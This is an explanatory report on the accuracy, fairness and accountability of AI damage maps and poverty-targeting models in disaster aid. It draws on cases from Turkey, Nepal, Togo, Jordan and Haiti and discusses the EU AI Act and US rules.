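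Cioppa and colleagues recommend using several scores and letting the end user of a map decide which errors matter most. In disaster response, the end user is normally a mapping service or an aid agency, so that organization would decide how to balance false alarms against missed homes, and the people in those homes would not automatically get a say. Cioppa and colleagues also discuss having an independent body keep test images secret so that developers cannot tune models to them, though somebody would have to pay to collect and label the images.

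### Who is likely to be missed

Some misses are close to random, but others repeatedly affect particular kinds of homes, such as buildings whose roofs survive while their walls or columns fail. Voelker and colleagues photographed one in Antakya. Engineers on the ground graded its damage as very heavy, but Microsoft's map gave it a damage score of 0%. People in multi-storey buildings are especially exposed to this error, because a satellite image shows one roof regardless of how many floors are beneath it.

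Damage maps can also miss damage when rubble lands outside a building's outline, which is how Robinson and colleagues explain the low recall in Turkey. That is probably part of the reason, but the merged outlines that Ramachandran and colleagues found can cause misses even when all the rubble stays inside the outline.

Small homes may share an outline with their neighbours or be too small for HASTE's damage totals, and in coarser images they can disappear. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested a model on free satellite images with 10-metre pixels. It worked well for wildfires, floods and tsunamis, which change large areas at once. It detected no damage from the 2017 earthquake in Mexico, because the damaged buildings were small and scattered across a dense city. A person looking at the same images could not see the damage either.

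Cloud cover can leave more people off the map than the model's errors do. It hid 59% of the building footprints in Black River, so the 96% recall applies only to buildings the satellite could see. If damage was as common under the cloud as elsewhere, the map flagged only about 39% of all damaged buildings in the area. Microsoft's team estimated that 31,000 buildings in Black River were damaged (95% confidence interval: 26,000 to 37,000), or 62% "of those large enough to assess".

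A home marked as damaged in one assessment can also be marked as undamaged in the next. In Toamasina, Madagascar, HASTE classified many buildings as damaged in February and as undamaged in late March. Some owners had presumably repaired their roofs, but Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in visibility or disagreement between the two models could also explain the change. If an agency took the March map as evidence of recovery, a family still living under a broken roof could lose its place in the queue for aid.

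There appear to be no published studies that measure the errors of damage maps by income or type of settlement. The maps might miss poor people more often, since poor families are more likely to live in small, crowded or unmapped homes. The nearest evidence comes from other humanitarian maps. *Under the Radar* (2021), which describes itself as the first fairness audit of humanitarian mapping from space, matched villages with constructed comparison villages. It found significant bias in predictions for scheduled castes and scheduled tribes, which are officially recognised disadvantaged groups in India. This makes a similar bias in damage maps plausible but does not show that one exists.

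Privacy rules are one obstacle to such a study. Manzini and colleagues note that agencies often cannot share inspectors' findings for individual buildings, and none of the 11 image datasets they reviewed included any. A study that inspected about 100 randomly chosen damaged homes in each type of neighbourhood would usually be large enough to detect a difference between recall of 80% in formal neighbourhoods and 60% in informal ones. Inspectors would have to look for those homes without using the map, because visiting only flagged buildings would leave out the damaged homes the map missed.

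### How maps compare with inspections

Developers could fairly object that these tests hold damage maps to a standard they were never meant to meet. Robinson and colleagues describe HASTE's maps as aids for setting priorities and say explicitly that they do not replace checks in the field. They also report the unfavourable Turkish results themselves. In *Why human touch remains key to crisis response*, Qehaja and Ramiah (2025) of UNDP take a similar view of digital tools in general. They call checking on the ground indispensable, but note that such tools provide in hours what used to take weeks or months.

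Damage maps can be ready much sooner than ground inspections. The tornado struck Rolling Fork on 24 March 2023, and the Red Cross had the damage map on 26 March, while its workers assessed homes over the following weeks. Inspections of health facilities often take weeks to months, according to Ramachandran and colleagues. *Post Earthquake Damage Mapping via Remote Sensing* reports that the size of the disaster zone, the weather and poor access greatly limited ground surveys in Turkey. Two days after a disaster, the realistic alternative to a map is often a few phone calls and whatever people can see from the main road. Those sources miss places too, and a map with a recall of 80% could well direct teams to places that nobody had phoned from. The accuracy tests cannot show how often this happens, because they compare maps with inspections, not how agencies allocated aid with and without a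 map.

Inspectors also make mistakes. Voelker and colleagues compared the Turkish ministry's ground survey with one by British-led earthquake engineers. The two surveys agreed on whether a building had collapsed in only 76.5% of cases. The engineers had chosen areas with varied damage, which makes agreement harder, and the surveys used different damage scales and took place on different dates. The ministry's survey recorded surprisingly few moderately damaged buildings, apparently because of its protocol. The ministry changed some findings on its website in the weeks after the earthquakes, presumably after residents objected. In Nepal, where no AI model was involved, an on-site survey wrongly left out tens of thousands of households.

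On-site surveys, despite their errors and delays, are better suited than damage maps to decisions about one home, because an inspector can see a cracked column, enter the building and ask the family what happened. The case for maps is much stronger for ranking areas in the first days, particularly if agencies treat cloud-covered areas as unknown and correct raw counts for known errors.

The developers' reply works better for false alarms than for missed homes. If the map wrongly flags 260 buildings in the invented town, inspectors will discover the errors when they arrive. But they will find the 400 damaged buildings the map missed only if they also visit places it didn't flag. When teams are scarce, those places come last, and some may never get a visit. An agency can therefore inspect every building on its list, as the developers advise, and still leave out the people whose homes the map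 missed.

False alarms become dangerous when an agency doesn't inspect buildings in person. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of physical inspections, according to a US National Academies study that Manzini and colleagues cite. People, not models, labelled the images, and their mistakes led to the demolition of repairable houses. The agencies then ruled out virtual inspections for future disasters.

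## Can models predict who needs help, and how have they been challenged?

Even a damage map without errors would not show an agency who needs help. In the old quarter of the invented town, three households each have a collapsed back wall, and the map gives their buildings the same score. The first is a tenant whose landlord is in no hurry to rebuild. She needs somewhere to live, but a rebuilding grant would go to her landlord. The second owns her house but has no insurance, so she needs money. The third is insured and has moved into his second home, and he may need little more than an engineer's visit.

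Nepal offers good evidence on this because, after the 2015 earthquake, the government offered the same grant, about US$3,000, for every heavily damaged house in the worst-hit districts outside the Kathmandu Valley. So differences in how quickly people rebuilt must have come largely from something other than the size of the grant. In *Beyond building damage*, Loos, Lallemant and colleagues (2020) surveyed 815 rural households in those districts four years after the earthquake and asked how close each felt to finishing its house. Owners of badly damaged houses were more likely to have finished than owners of lightly damaged ones, perhaps because they had no choice but to rebuild.

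The team then trained a model to predict which of the 426 households with severely damaged or collapsed homes had not finished rebuilding. Its inputs were 38 facts about each place that an agency could have looked up within weeks of the earthquake, such as the share of people over 60 and the strength of the shaking. The best version had a ROC-AUC of 0.84, where guessing should give 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. However, the test covered only about 80 households, and randomly generated scores reached 0.60 on them, so the true figure could easily be somewhat lower.

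Distance from a market for building materials was the most useful input. Households near a market were less likely to have finished rebuilding, apparently because people in remote places used local materials while those near markets were saving up to buy theirs. An official who assumed that remote villages would recover last would have been wrong. Loos (2023) adds in *Big data for whom?*, a later account of the research, that landslide risk and food insecurity also predicted who fell behind. The least resilient households were the least visible in the data that agencies had after the earthquake, and she warns that estimates from such models should not replace household surveys.

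*Seen and unseen vulnerabilities* (Tan, McCaughey and colleagues, 2024) used the survey to check Nepal's official needs assessment, which had guided the recovery plan. The assessment was right that poor households would struggle. Those with too little income before the earthquake had about half the odds of having finished their repairs, and controlling for housing damage barely changed the results. But the assessment barely covered debt, and households already in debt had nearly twice the odds of worse health four years later. This finding is tentative, because the link disappeared when the researchers measured health changes on a three-point scale. The assessment also listed households headed by women as vulnerable. These households did fairly well on housing comfort and community help, while women in households headed by men did worst, a difference that a model scoring whole households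 could not detect.

Other Nepalese research supports this. In *Navigating multidimensional household recoveries following the 2015 Nepal earthquakes*, Spoon, Gerkey and colleagues (2020) surveyed 400 households in settlements where the earthquakes had catastrophically damaged every house. Households that lived from farming and herding had more trouble recovering than those with more varied, market-based incomes. A damage map would have ranked these settlements about equally. However, none of this research helps much with the tenant in the old quarter, because nearly everyone in Tan and colleagues' sample owned their home.

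### How a poverty map is made

Needs-prediction models estimate poverty, hunger or other need from satellite, phone or similar data. Few agencies can wait four years to learn who recovered from a disaster, so most of these models predict something that surveys measured beforehand, usually wealth. In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) built such maps for ten countries.

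They began with household surveys. In most of the countries, interviewers had recorded what each household owned, and statisticians had combined the answers into a wealth index. Averaging the index over a village or neighbourhood gives its label, *y*. Next, software converted satellite images of the same places into a list of features, *x*, using MOSAIKS, the feature set that HASTE also uses by default. The researchers then fitted a regression, which finds the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

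$$\sum_i (y_i - b - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part grows with the error in predicted wealth for surveyed places. The second penalises large weights, which stops the model from fitting chance patterns in the survey data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted model then estimates wealth as *b* + *w* · *x* for any place that has an image, including the many that no interviewer visited.

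The features describe what a place looks like from above, so the map can reflect debt, insurance and whether families rent only if these tend to go with something visible. Every household in an area also gets the same estimate. Unless someone takes new images and runs new surveys, the map describes the place before the disaster, so a fishing village that has lost its boats keeps its old score.

The measure of poverty that a model is trained to predict can itself miss poor areas. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) compared a census-based index of housing and assets in Sri Lanka with an official estimate of poverty based on consumption. Of the 25 divisions that were poorest by consumption, only 17 were also among the poorest 25 by the index. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would have left out the other eight.

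### Where poverty maps go wrong

In the ten countries, the maps explained between 47% and 70% of the variation in wealth. Much of that accuracy came from distinguishing towns from countryside, since towns are richer on average and easy to recognise from above. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock found that the maps were worse at ranking places within towns, within rural areas, or both. They simulated aid programmes aimed at the poorest fifth of places. The maps correctly identified 54–71% of those places in nationwide programmes, depending on the country, 46–65% in programmes covering only urban areas, and 38–73% in those covering only rural areas.

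A storm or an earthquake often hits a single city or rural district. The agency then needs a ranking within that area, where the map is likely to be less accurate than its national score suggests.

The errors also favoured different people in different countries. A regression pulls its estimates towards the average, so the poorest villages tend to look less poor than they are. In eight countries, including Kenya, India and Peru, the simulated programmes gave rural areas 1–5 percentage points less of the aid than accurate data would have. In the Philippines and the United States, they gave rural areas 2–3 points too much, probably because the model associated built-up land with wealth and overlooked poor people in cities. The researchers tried adjusting the average estimate separately for urban and rural areas, which helped in several countries but could make the errors worse in the Philippines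 and the United States. This correction also needed reliable records of which places were urban, and using the satellite images to guess that did not help much.

Algama and colleagues found similar unevenness in Sri Lanka, where they combined satellite data with phone records to rank almost 14,000 of the country's smallest administrative units. The model found 83% of the poorest quarter, compared with 45% for a ranking by how dark each place is at night. The researchers then trained it on eight provinces at a time and tested it on the ninth. It found 94% of the poorest quarter in the wealthy Western Province but only 46% in the Northern Province, which the civil war had badly affected. Choosing at random would find 25%. These figures show how much accuracy can vary within a country, but the data date from 2012 and 2013, so they don't show how well the map would work there today.

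In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) examined how wrong each estimate could be. Their model explains 75% of the variation in neighbourhood wealth across 38 African countries, which is close to the best published results. But for its ranges to contain the correct score 90% of the time, they typically have to be 29 points wide on a scale of 0 to 100. Around the average score, a range that wide runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator. With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's single best estimates put 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line.

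Their remedy is to allow the model to give no firm answer for some neighbourhoods. The researchers set aside some surveyed neighbourhoods that were not used to train the model and pick out those truly below the poverty line. If there are 200 of these and the policymaker will accept wrongly ruling out 5%, the researchers widen the model's ranges until only about ten fall entirely above the line. They do the same for neighbourhoods that are not poor. A new neighbourhood gets a firm answer only if its whole range falls on one side of the line. In their test, 69% of neighbourhoods got a firm answer, and the rest were classed as "indeterminate".

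The same paper proposes a way of giving out aid based on this. The agency pays neighbourhoods that are clearly poor, leaves out those that are clearly not, and sends interviewers to the uncertain ones. In simulations for 17 countries, this delivered more money per eligible recipient than either surveying everyone or giving everyone an equal share. It also requires someone to write down what share of poor neighbourhoods the programme may miss, which would give affected people a specific figure to dispute.

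The guarantee holds only on average, so the 5% could all come from one ethnic group or one kind of settlement. It also requires the surveyed neighbourhoods to resemble those where the agency will use the model, and a flood can make them differ overnight. Pettersson and colleagues sensibly recommend a small, recent survey in each new area, but this is hard to do in the first week after a disaster.

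### Togo's Novissi programme

Togo tested this kind of targeting on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. As after a natural disaster, the government had to find people in need quickly, without a register of the poor. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, which sent small payments to people's phones, at first mainly to informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Later that year the charity GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty, helped extend the program to poor rural areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues designed and evaluated the targeting method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

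The researchers first used a satellite-based wealth map to pick the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. Within those cantons, a second model estimated each phone subscriber's poverty from records of calls, texts and other phone use. They had trained this model on survey answers from thousands of subscribers, matched to their phone records. There was enough money for 29% of people in the chosen cantons, so the researchers tested how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss.

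| Way of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on their phones | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
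| The best rule based on occupation | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | Served as the yardstick | 37% |

A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's living standard from a few facts about it, such as what it owns. Togo could not have used one in 2020 because it had no register with those facts. Among the options open to the government, the phone model did best in the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poorest people. The measure of poverty used to check the rural results was also a formula, and it captured only 48% of the variation in consumption, so some of the people counted as correctly chosen may not have been among the poorest.

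The table also covers only people with phone records. Novissi required a phone, a voter card and the ability to read a menu, and people who registered needed four attempts on average. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. If the poorest people tried and succeeded at the same rates, the model would have assessed about 29 in 100 of them and accepted about 14. For many people, registration was therefore a bigger obstacle than the model's errors, and a better algorithm would not have helped those who had never heard of the programme.

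Phone ownership was also unequal. In rural Togo, 71% of men had a phone but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only for people in the phone data. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary by a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, notes that the programme would miss the roughly 15% of households without a phone. It adds that older methods may do better when there is time to collect data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, cites research showing a similar problem in Rwanda, where phone users were considerably richer and better educated than the population as a whole.

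Phone models also lose accuracy quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10–14%, which cancelled most of the advantage over choosing whole areas. An earthquake could have a similar effect in a day, as people lose their phones, leave home or call relatives more than usual. Aiken and colleagues note that the people a disaster hits hardest may not be the poorest, and suggest training a model on falls in consumption instead. That would come closer to measuring need, but someone would have to survey people after the disaster to get the labels.

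An applicant refused by the phone model would have had little to dispute, because the score depended on a complex combination of calling habits. Even someone who saw every input could not easily say which one was wrong. Under the original rule, by contrast, a market trader whom the voter register listed as a civil servant could point to the mistake.

### What agencies have tried in disasters

After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, GiveDirectly used Google's satellite damage estimates and poverty data to choose poor, badly hit neighbourhoods. It offered people there US$700 through a phone app that recipients of food assistance use to check their balance. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, it made similar payments of US$1,000 to about 1,000 households in North Carolina. Using both datasets avoids sending cash to wealthy owners of damaged homes. The app makes payment quick because its users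 have already proved to the government that they have a low income. But poor families in the chosen neighbourhoods could miss the offer if they had never claimed food assistance or were recent immigrants not entitled to it. There appears to be no published exclusion error for either programme, so it is hard to say how many families were missed in this way.

Some agencies pay people before a disaster. They agree on a forecast threshold, a list of recipients and an amount, and release the money when the forecast passes the threshold. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about US$53 each to more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before the flood peaked. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households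 without the money. This is some of the best evidence that a forecast can improve aid, although the forecasts came from conventional river models, not machine learning.

AI could extend such schemes to rivers without gauges. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report that Google forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries. A good forecast shows when to pay and roughly where, but someone still has to list the households to pay. If a predicted flood doesn't come, poor families still have money they can use. If the forecast misses a flood, nobody gets the early payment, and the people affected may not know that payment depended on a threshold.

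The World Food Programme also estimates hunger with its HungerMap, which combines phone surveys in some countries with predictions for places that have no recent survey. Martini, Bracci and colleagues report in *Machine learning can guide food security efforts when primary data are not available* (2022) that the models behind this approach explained up to 81% of the variation in how many people eat too little. As Pettersson and colleagues showed for wealth, a model can explain most of the variation and still be too imprecise for a decision about one district. The estimates also cover whole regions, so they can help an agency decide where to run a survey but not which families to feed.

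Social media posts come closer to what people say they need. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, researchers in Qatar worked with UNDP to sort two million posts that mentioned a location. Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, checked the results against 500 posts whose correct categories they had established. Their language model found 99% of the reports of missing people, though only about half of the posts it put in that category belonged there. It found 48% of general requests for help and 40% of posts about shelter. The shelter category included both requests and offers, so a district with many spare rooms could look like one with many homeless families. The team left out Syria because it had too little data from there. Maps of need built from posts also lack data from smaller areas where people have lost power or never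 used the platform.

Combining imagery with surveys of people's well-being seems to be the most promising approach. *High-resolution imagery and neural networks link post-tsunami land cover changes*, a 2026 study, concludes that the two together give a much fuller picture of a disaster than either alone. But surveys are slow and expensive, which is why agencies turned to models.

### Seattle's missing store

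One of the best-known challenges to a disaster model came from a city official who knew the local streets. One Concern, a Californian start-up, sold software that estimated block-by-block damage within minutes of an earthquake, and advertised it as 85% accurate. In August 2019 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Sheri Fink, *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response May Be Too Good to Be True*.

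Fink reported that T.J. McDonald, who worked in Seattle's emergency management office, had found a large Costco store greyed out in the software's simulation of an earthquake. If the store had collapsed on a busy afternoon, rescuers relying on the map would have had no reason to go there. One Concern acknowledged that its calculations missed many commercial areas because they relied largely on residential census data. Fink also concluded from interviews and documents that the company had often exaggerated what its tools could do and had kept outside experts from reviewing its methods. Insurers, whose interests can differ from those of rescuers, were among its main investors and customers.

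The missing store does not show how accurate the software was elsewhere, and a simulation is the right time to find such a fault. The company's refusal of outside review is more serious, because it left buyers with only the company's own figure. McDonald could spot the problem because he had access to the map before any earthquake and knew what should have been on it, while shoppers and shop workers had neither the access nor the knowledge. One Concern later concentrated on selling risk analysis to businesses, though it is unclear how much the article influenced that.

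### Jordan's poverty ranking

The other challenge concerns a welfare programme, but it is unusual because it started from the accounts of people an algorithm had ranked. Jordan's National Aid Fund runs a cash programme called Takaful with financing from the World Bank. A formula uses 57 indicators to rank applicant families by poverty, and the money goes to those ranked poorest. In June 2023 Human Rights Watch published *Automated Neglect*, which drew on interviews with 70 people, including families who had applied.

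The report argued that several indicators were poor guides to hardship. A family might use a lot of electricity because its home is badly insulated and its appliances are old. Some applicants believed that owning a car had counted against them, even though the car was old and they needed it to get to work. The programme also treated the head of the household as the applicant and counted only Jordanian citizens, which disadvantaged Jordanian women married to foreigners. The formula's weights were not public, so families could not tell which answer had lost them the payment.

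This is strong evidence of how the ranking could go wrong but weaker evidence of how often it did, because interviews with 70 people cannot provide an estimate of exclusion error like the one for Togo. An applicant's belief about the car may also have been mistaken, but because the weights were secret, neither the applicants nor Human Rights Watch could do the calculation needed to check it.

The World Bank defended targeting as a way to get limited money to the poorest families. Human Rights Watch wanted Jordan to move towards social protection for everyone, so the two disagreed about more than the quality of the formula. The Togo study partly supports the Bank. Aiken and colleagues calculated that, with a fixed budget, every targeting method they simulated could do more good than tiny equal payments to everyone, provided that the programme chose the right number of recipients. Human Rights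 Watch questions whether the budget should be fixed, which accuracy tests cannot determine. After a disaster, the budget for the first weeks usually is fixed, so the case for some kind of ranking is stronger than in a permanent welfare system.

The report drew wide public attention to the formula but does not seem to have ended the ranking. As in Nepal, correcting a fact is different from changing a rule. A Jordanian family could in principle show that its recorded electricity use was wrong, but if the figure was right and the family was still poor, it would have had to challenge the formula itself.

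Algama and colleagues propose a procedure that would cover both kinds of complaint. Officials and community representatives would agree on eligibility and budget before anyone runs the model. The model's ranking would guide where interviewers go, and people could correct omissions and appeal. A low score alone would never exclude a household. Nobody has yet tested this procedure in Sri Lanka, and it would need interviewers and appeal staff, both of which aid agencies are cutting.

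## Who must answer when an AI-assisted decision leaves someone out?

Somebody has to receive the kind of appeal that Algama and colleagues propose, and after a disaster it is often hard to tell who that should be. In the invented town, assessment teams went to the new estate first because the damage map ranked it above the old quarter, where many walls had failed under roofs that looked intact from above. Seven organisations contributed to that decision. The table lists them in order from the street back to the satellite, with the government last because it can intervene at any stage.

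| Organisation | What it decided | What it knew | To whom it can point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local partner | Which households to register in the streets the aid organisation gave it | That walls in the old quarter had fallen | The aid organisation, which chose the streets |
| Aid organisation | To start with the estate | The ranking, but probably not how often the map missed damage | The coordinating body, whose map everyone was using |
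| Coordinating body | Which map to circulate | That the map needed field checks | The mapping service, and the agencies that skipped the checks |
| Mapping service | Which examples to label as damaged, and where to set the cut-off | How well the map agreed with its own reading of the images | The model builder, and the users it had warned |
| Model builder | How the software measures damage | That intact roofs can hide damage | The mapping service, which ran the software |
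| Imagery supplier | When to photograph the town, and from what angle | How sharp and how cloudy the images were | Everyone who interpreted them |
| Government | Which outside help to accept, and which figures to make official | What its local officials had reported | The agencies that supplied the map |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. In Venezuela, Microsoft's team both built HASTE and used it to map the coast, which shortened the chain.

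Most of the excuses in the last column are true. The model builder knew that intact roofs can hide damage but had never heard of the old quarter. The local partner had seen the fallen walls but didn't know the map would miss them. Nobody was responsible for putting those two facts together, so every organisation could do its own part well, and even publish an honest warning, without preventing the mistake.

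When many people contribute to a result, it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens discusses four ways to deal with it. The forum that judges the case can hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for their own contribution.

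Most of these work better inside one ministry than along a chain of seven organisations. No one heads the chain, because OCHA coordinates aid organisations but cannot give them orders. Making all seven equally responsible would be unfair to the satellite operator. If each answers only for its own contribution, all seven can give the old quarter a reasonable explanation, but it still doesn't get an assessment team.

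The remaining option is to hold one organisation responsible for the whole decision, and the aid organisation is the best candidate. It chose the estate, and the Core Humanitarian Standard applies to its criteria even if it borrowed them. It could also have asked its local partner what the streets looked like. The government has a duty too, since a 1991 UN General Assembly resolution gives each state the first responsibility for disaster victims on its territory.

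The aid organisation may be unable to explain the map. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve call this responsibility without control in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, which introduces a planned assurance framework called SAFE AI. They argue that even the most capable agency cannot verify its own claims about a system if the supplier does not let it see how the system works. This applies more to secretive products such as One Concern's than to HASTE, whose makers publish their methods and error rates. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* also treats the main risks as structural, lying more in governance, authority and remedy than in the technology.

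### Why staff review misses a missing neighbourhood

The human checks that agencies often cite in reply can raise the map's precision by removing false alarms, but they leave its recall unchanged because nothing prompts a reviewer at a desk to look at buildings the map missed. The same is true of an inspector who visits only flagged buildings.

She could also review the rest. The map of the invented town leaves about 8,140 buildings unflagged, and 400 of them, about one in twenty, are damaged. At 100 buildings an hour, a faster pace than Valentijn and colleagues thought possible, checking them would take about 81 hours, compared with 19 hours for the flagged ones. She would still be using the same image the model used, so the roofs in the old quarter would still look intact.

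People also tend to be less vigilant when they have an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students respond to events on their instruments in a simulated flying task. When the aid failed to announce certain events, students who had it responded to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without an aid, although the instruments showed the events just as clearly to both groups. The participants were not professionals, and reading a damage map is a different task, but an analyst in a hurry seems at least as likely to make a similar mistake and assume that a blank area on the map is undamaged.

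Site visits would quickly reveal the error if someone ordered them. Suppose the old quarter has 1,000 unflagged buildings, 300 of them damaged. An inspector who visited 20 at random would find about six damaged ones on average, and the chance of finding none would be below one in a thousand. But a coordinator with too few teams has no obvious reason to send one for a morning to streets where the map shows little damage.

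### UN immunity and the Haiti cholera case

If nobody catches the error, residents might go to court. But several organisations in a typical chain belong to the UN, and the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. In return, Section 29 requires the UN to provide an appropriate way of settling disputes "of a private law character", such as a claim over a traffic accident.

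A cholera epidemic in Haiti tested how well this arrangement serves people whom the UN has harmed. In October 2010, nine months after an earthquake, cholera broke out near a base of UN peacekeepers who had recently arrived from Nepal. Investigators traced it to sewage from the base. Almost 10,000 people died and more than 800,000 fell ill.

Lawyers filed claims with the UN on behalf of 5,000 victims in 2011. In 2013 the UN replied that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would mean reviewing political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York (*Georges v. United Nations*), arguing that the UN had forfeited its immunity by failing to offer the settlement procedure that Section 29 requires. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2016, holding that the treaty does not make immunity conditional on the UN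 meeting its own obligations.

Publicity achieved more than the lawsuit. In December 2016 UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that the UN had not done enough about the outbreak, and the UN proposed a US$400 million programme to fight cholera and support victims. In 2020 a group of UN human rights experts complained that the UN had raised only about 5% of the money.

Residents of the old quarter would have a much weaker case than Haiti's cholera victims. Scientists could match the Haitian strain to one from Nepal, but the residents would have to prove that the map changed where aid went and that they would otherwise have received some. The UN could also argue far more plausibly that a choice between neighbourhoods is a policy matter than that a leaking sewage pipe is one. Its immunity covers both the triage of areas and decisions about individual households.

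The UN has good reason to be immune from national courts, because a hostile government could otherwise use its own courts to obstruct a relief operation. That reason does not apply to an independent claims panel, which the UN could set up under Section 29 without waiving its immunity.

Technology companies and most charities have no comparable immunity. A person suing one would still have to find a court willing to hear the case and show that the organisation owed her a duty of care, usually without a contract to rely on. Licences for open data and software also often disclaim liability for errors.

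### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives people in the EU more legal protection. Most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, and two of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III are relevant to disaster aid. Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance. Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches first responders or sets priorities for dispatching them.

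A model that helped a government choose which families received a disaster grant would fall under point 5(a). A map that ranks districts for tents and blankets would probably not fall under 5(a) or 5(d), since it does not evaluate any person's eligibility and handing out tents is not really first response. Point 5(d) could cover a map used during the rescue phase to send search-and-rescue teams to the worst streets, because it concerns dispatch, whether to a person or a place. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a section on point 5(d).

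According to Kowalski (2026) in *AI Act*, a law firm's summary, the draft guidelines would classify a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved in the decision. Systems that jointly influence an individual decision would count as one, so an agency could not keep a damage map and a poverty model below the high-risk threshold by treating them as separate systems.

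The Act also lets a provider judge for itself that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk of harm. Makers of damage maps already describe them as preparation for field checks, so they could well use this exemption, though they would still have to register the system in an EU database. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, such as a model that scores people by their phone records.

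If a system is high-risk, three provisions give affected people something to use:

| Provision | What it requires | Does it help with the triage of areas? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | The organisation using the system tells people that it helps make decisions about them | Probably not, because nobody decides about a particular person | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Public bodies, and private ones providing public services, assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use | Yes, because the assessment covers groups as well as individuals | 2 December 2027 |
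| Article 86 | The organisation explains the system's role and the main elements of its decision to a person it has seriously affected | Doubtful, because the person must be the subject of a decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first two by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems meant for public authorities that were already in use before December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Other systems in use before that December stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

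The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Although the regulation did not postpone the right itself, a family that asked for an explanation today would probably have no enforceable claim.

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the duty to explain falls on the organisation using the system, not on its maker. This helps a family that knows which agency refused it but not who supplied the system. The right to an explanation also applies when a person made the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers only solely automated decisions. Article 86 does not require anyone to reconsider the decision, so its value depends on whether the family can use the explanation in an appeal.

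Article 27 could help a missed neighbourhood more. The assessment it requires must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harm they could suffer and the arrangements for complaints. The organisation sends the results to a national supervisor, and public authorities must put a summary in the EU database. Anyone can also complain to the supervisor about a suspected breach of the Act. A residents' association could therefore object that a city had ranked its districts with a high-risk system without doing the assessment, but it could not demand a new ranking.

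The Act's protection ends roughly at the EU's borders. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it covers providers anywhere if they place a system on the EU market, users based in the EU, and systems whose output is used there. The Act would therefore apply to AI used in the response to an earthquake in Italy, but it would not help a family in Catia La Mar if a Venezuelan ministry passed over their street because of an American company's map.

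### What FEMA must do

In the United States, the main federal rules on AI bind government agencies but not charities. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact and monitor them. They must also give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the systems, although their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

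The definition extends to public safety and access to government services, so it could cover a map that ranks neighbourhoods for rescue. The provision on appeals is narrower because it concerns individuals affected by an AI-enabled decision. An agency can also argue that a damage map was just one of several inputs and so not a "principal basis" for any decision. As the Venezuelan case showed, an outsider would find that hard to disprove.

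FEMA, the federal disaster agency, lists damage assessment among its uses of AI. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, explains that machine learning sorts buildings in images by level of damage and greatly reduces the number that people have to review. This saves days of work when the excluded buildings are intact, but if the system excludes a damaged building, no reviewer will have a chance to catch the mistake.

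A household that FEMA turns down can appeal within 60 days of the date on its decision letter. It can request its file and send evidence such as a builder's estimate, and FEMA should normally reply within 90 days. The owner of a house with a collapsed back wall could win without learning whether a model had scored the house, because the appeal concerns the state of the house. The woman in the old quarter could expect much less from most aid organisations. FEMA's system also starts with the household's application, so a family in a street that the map missed can still apply.

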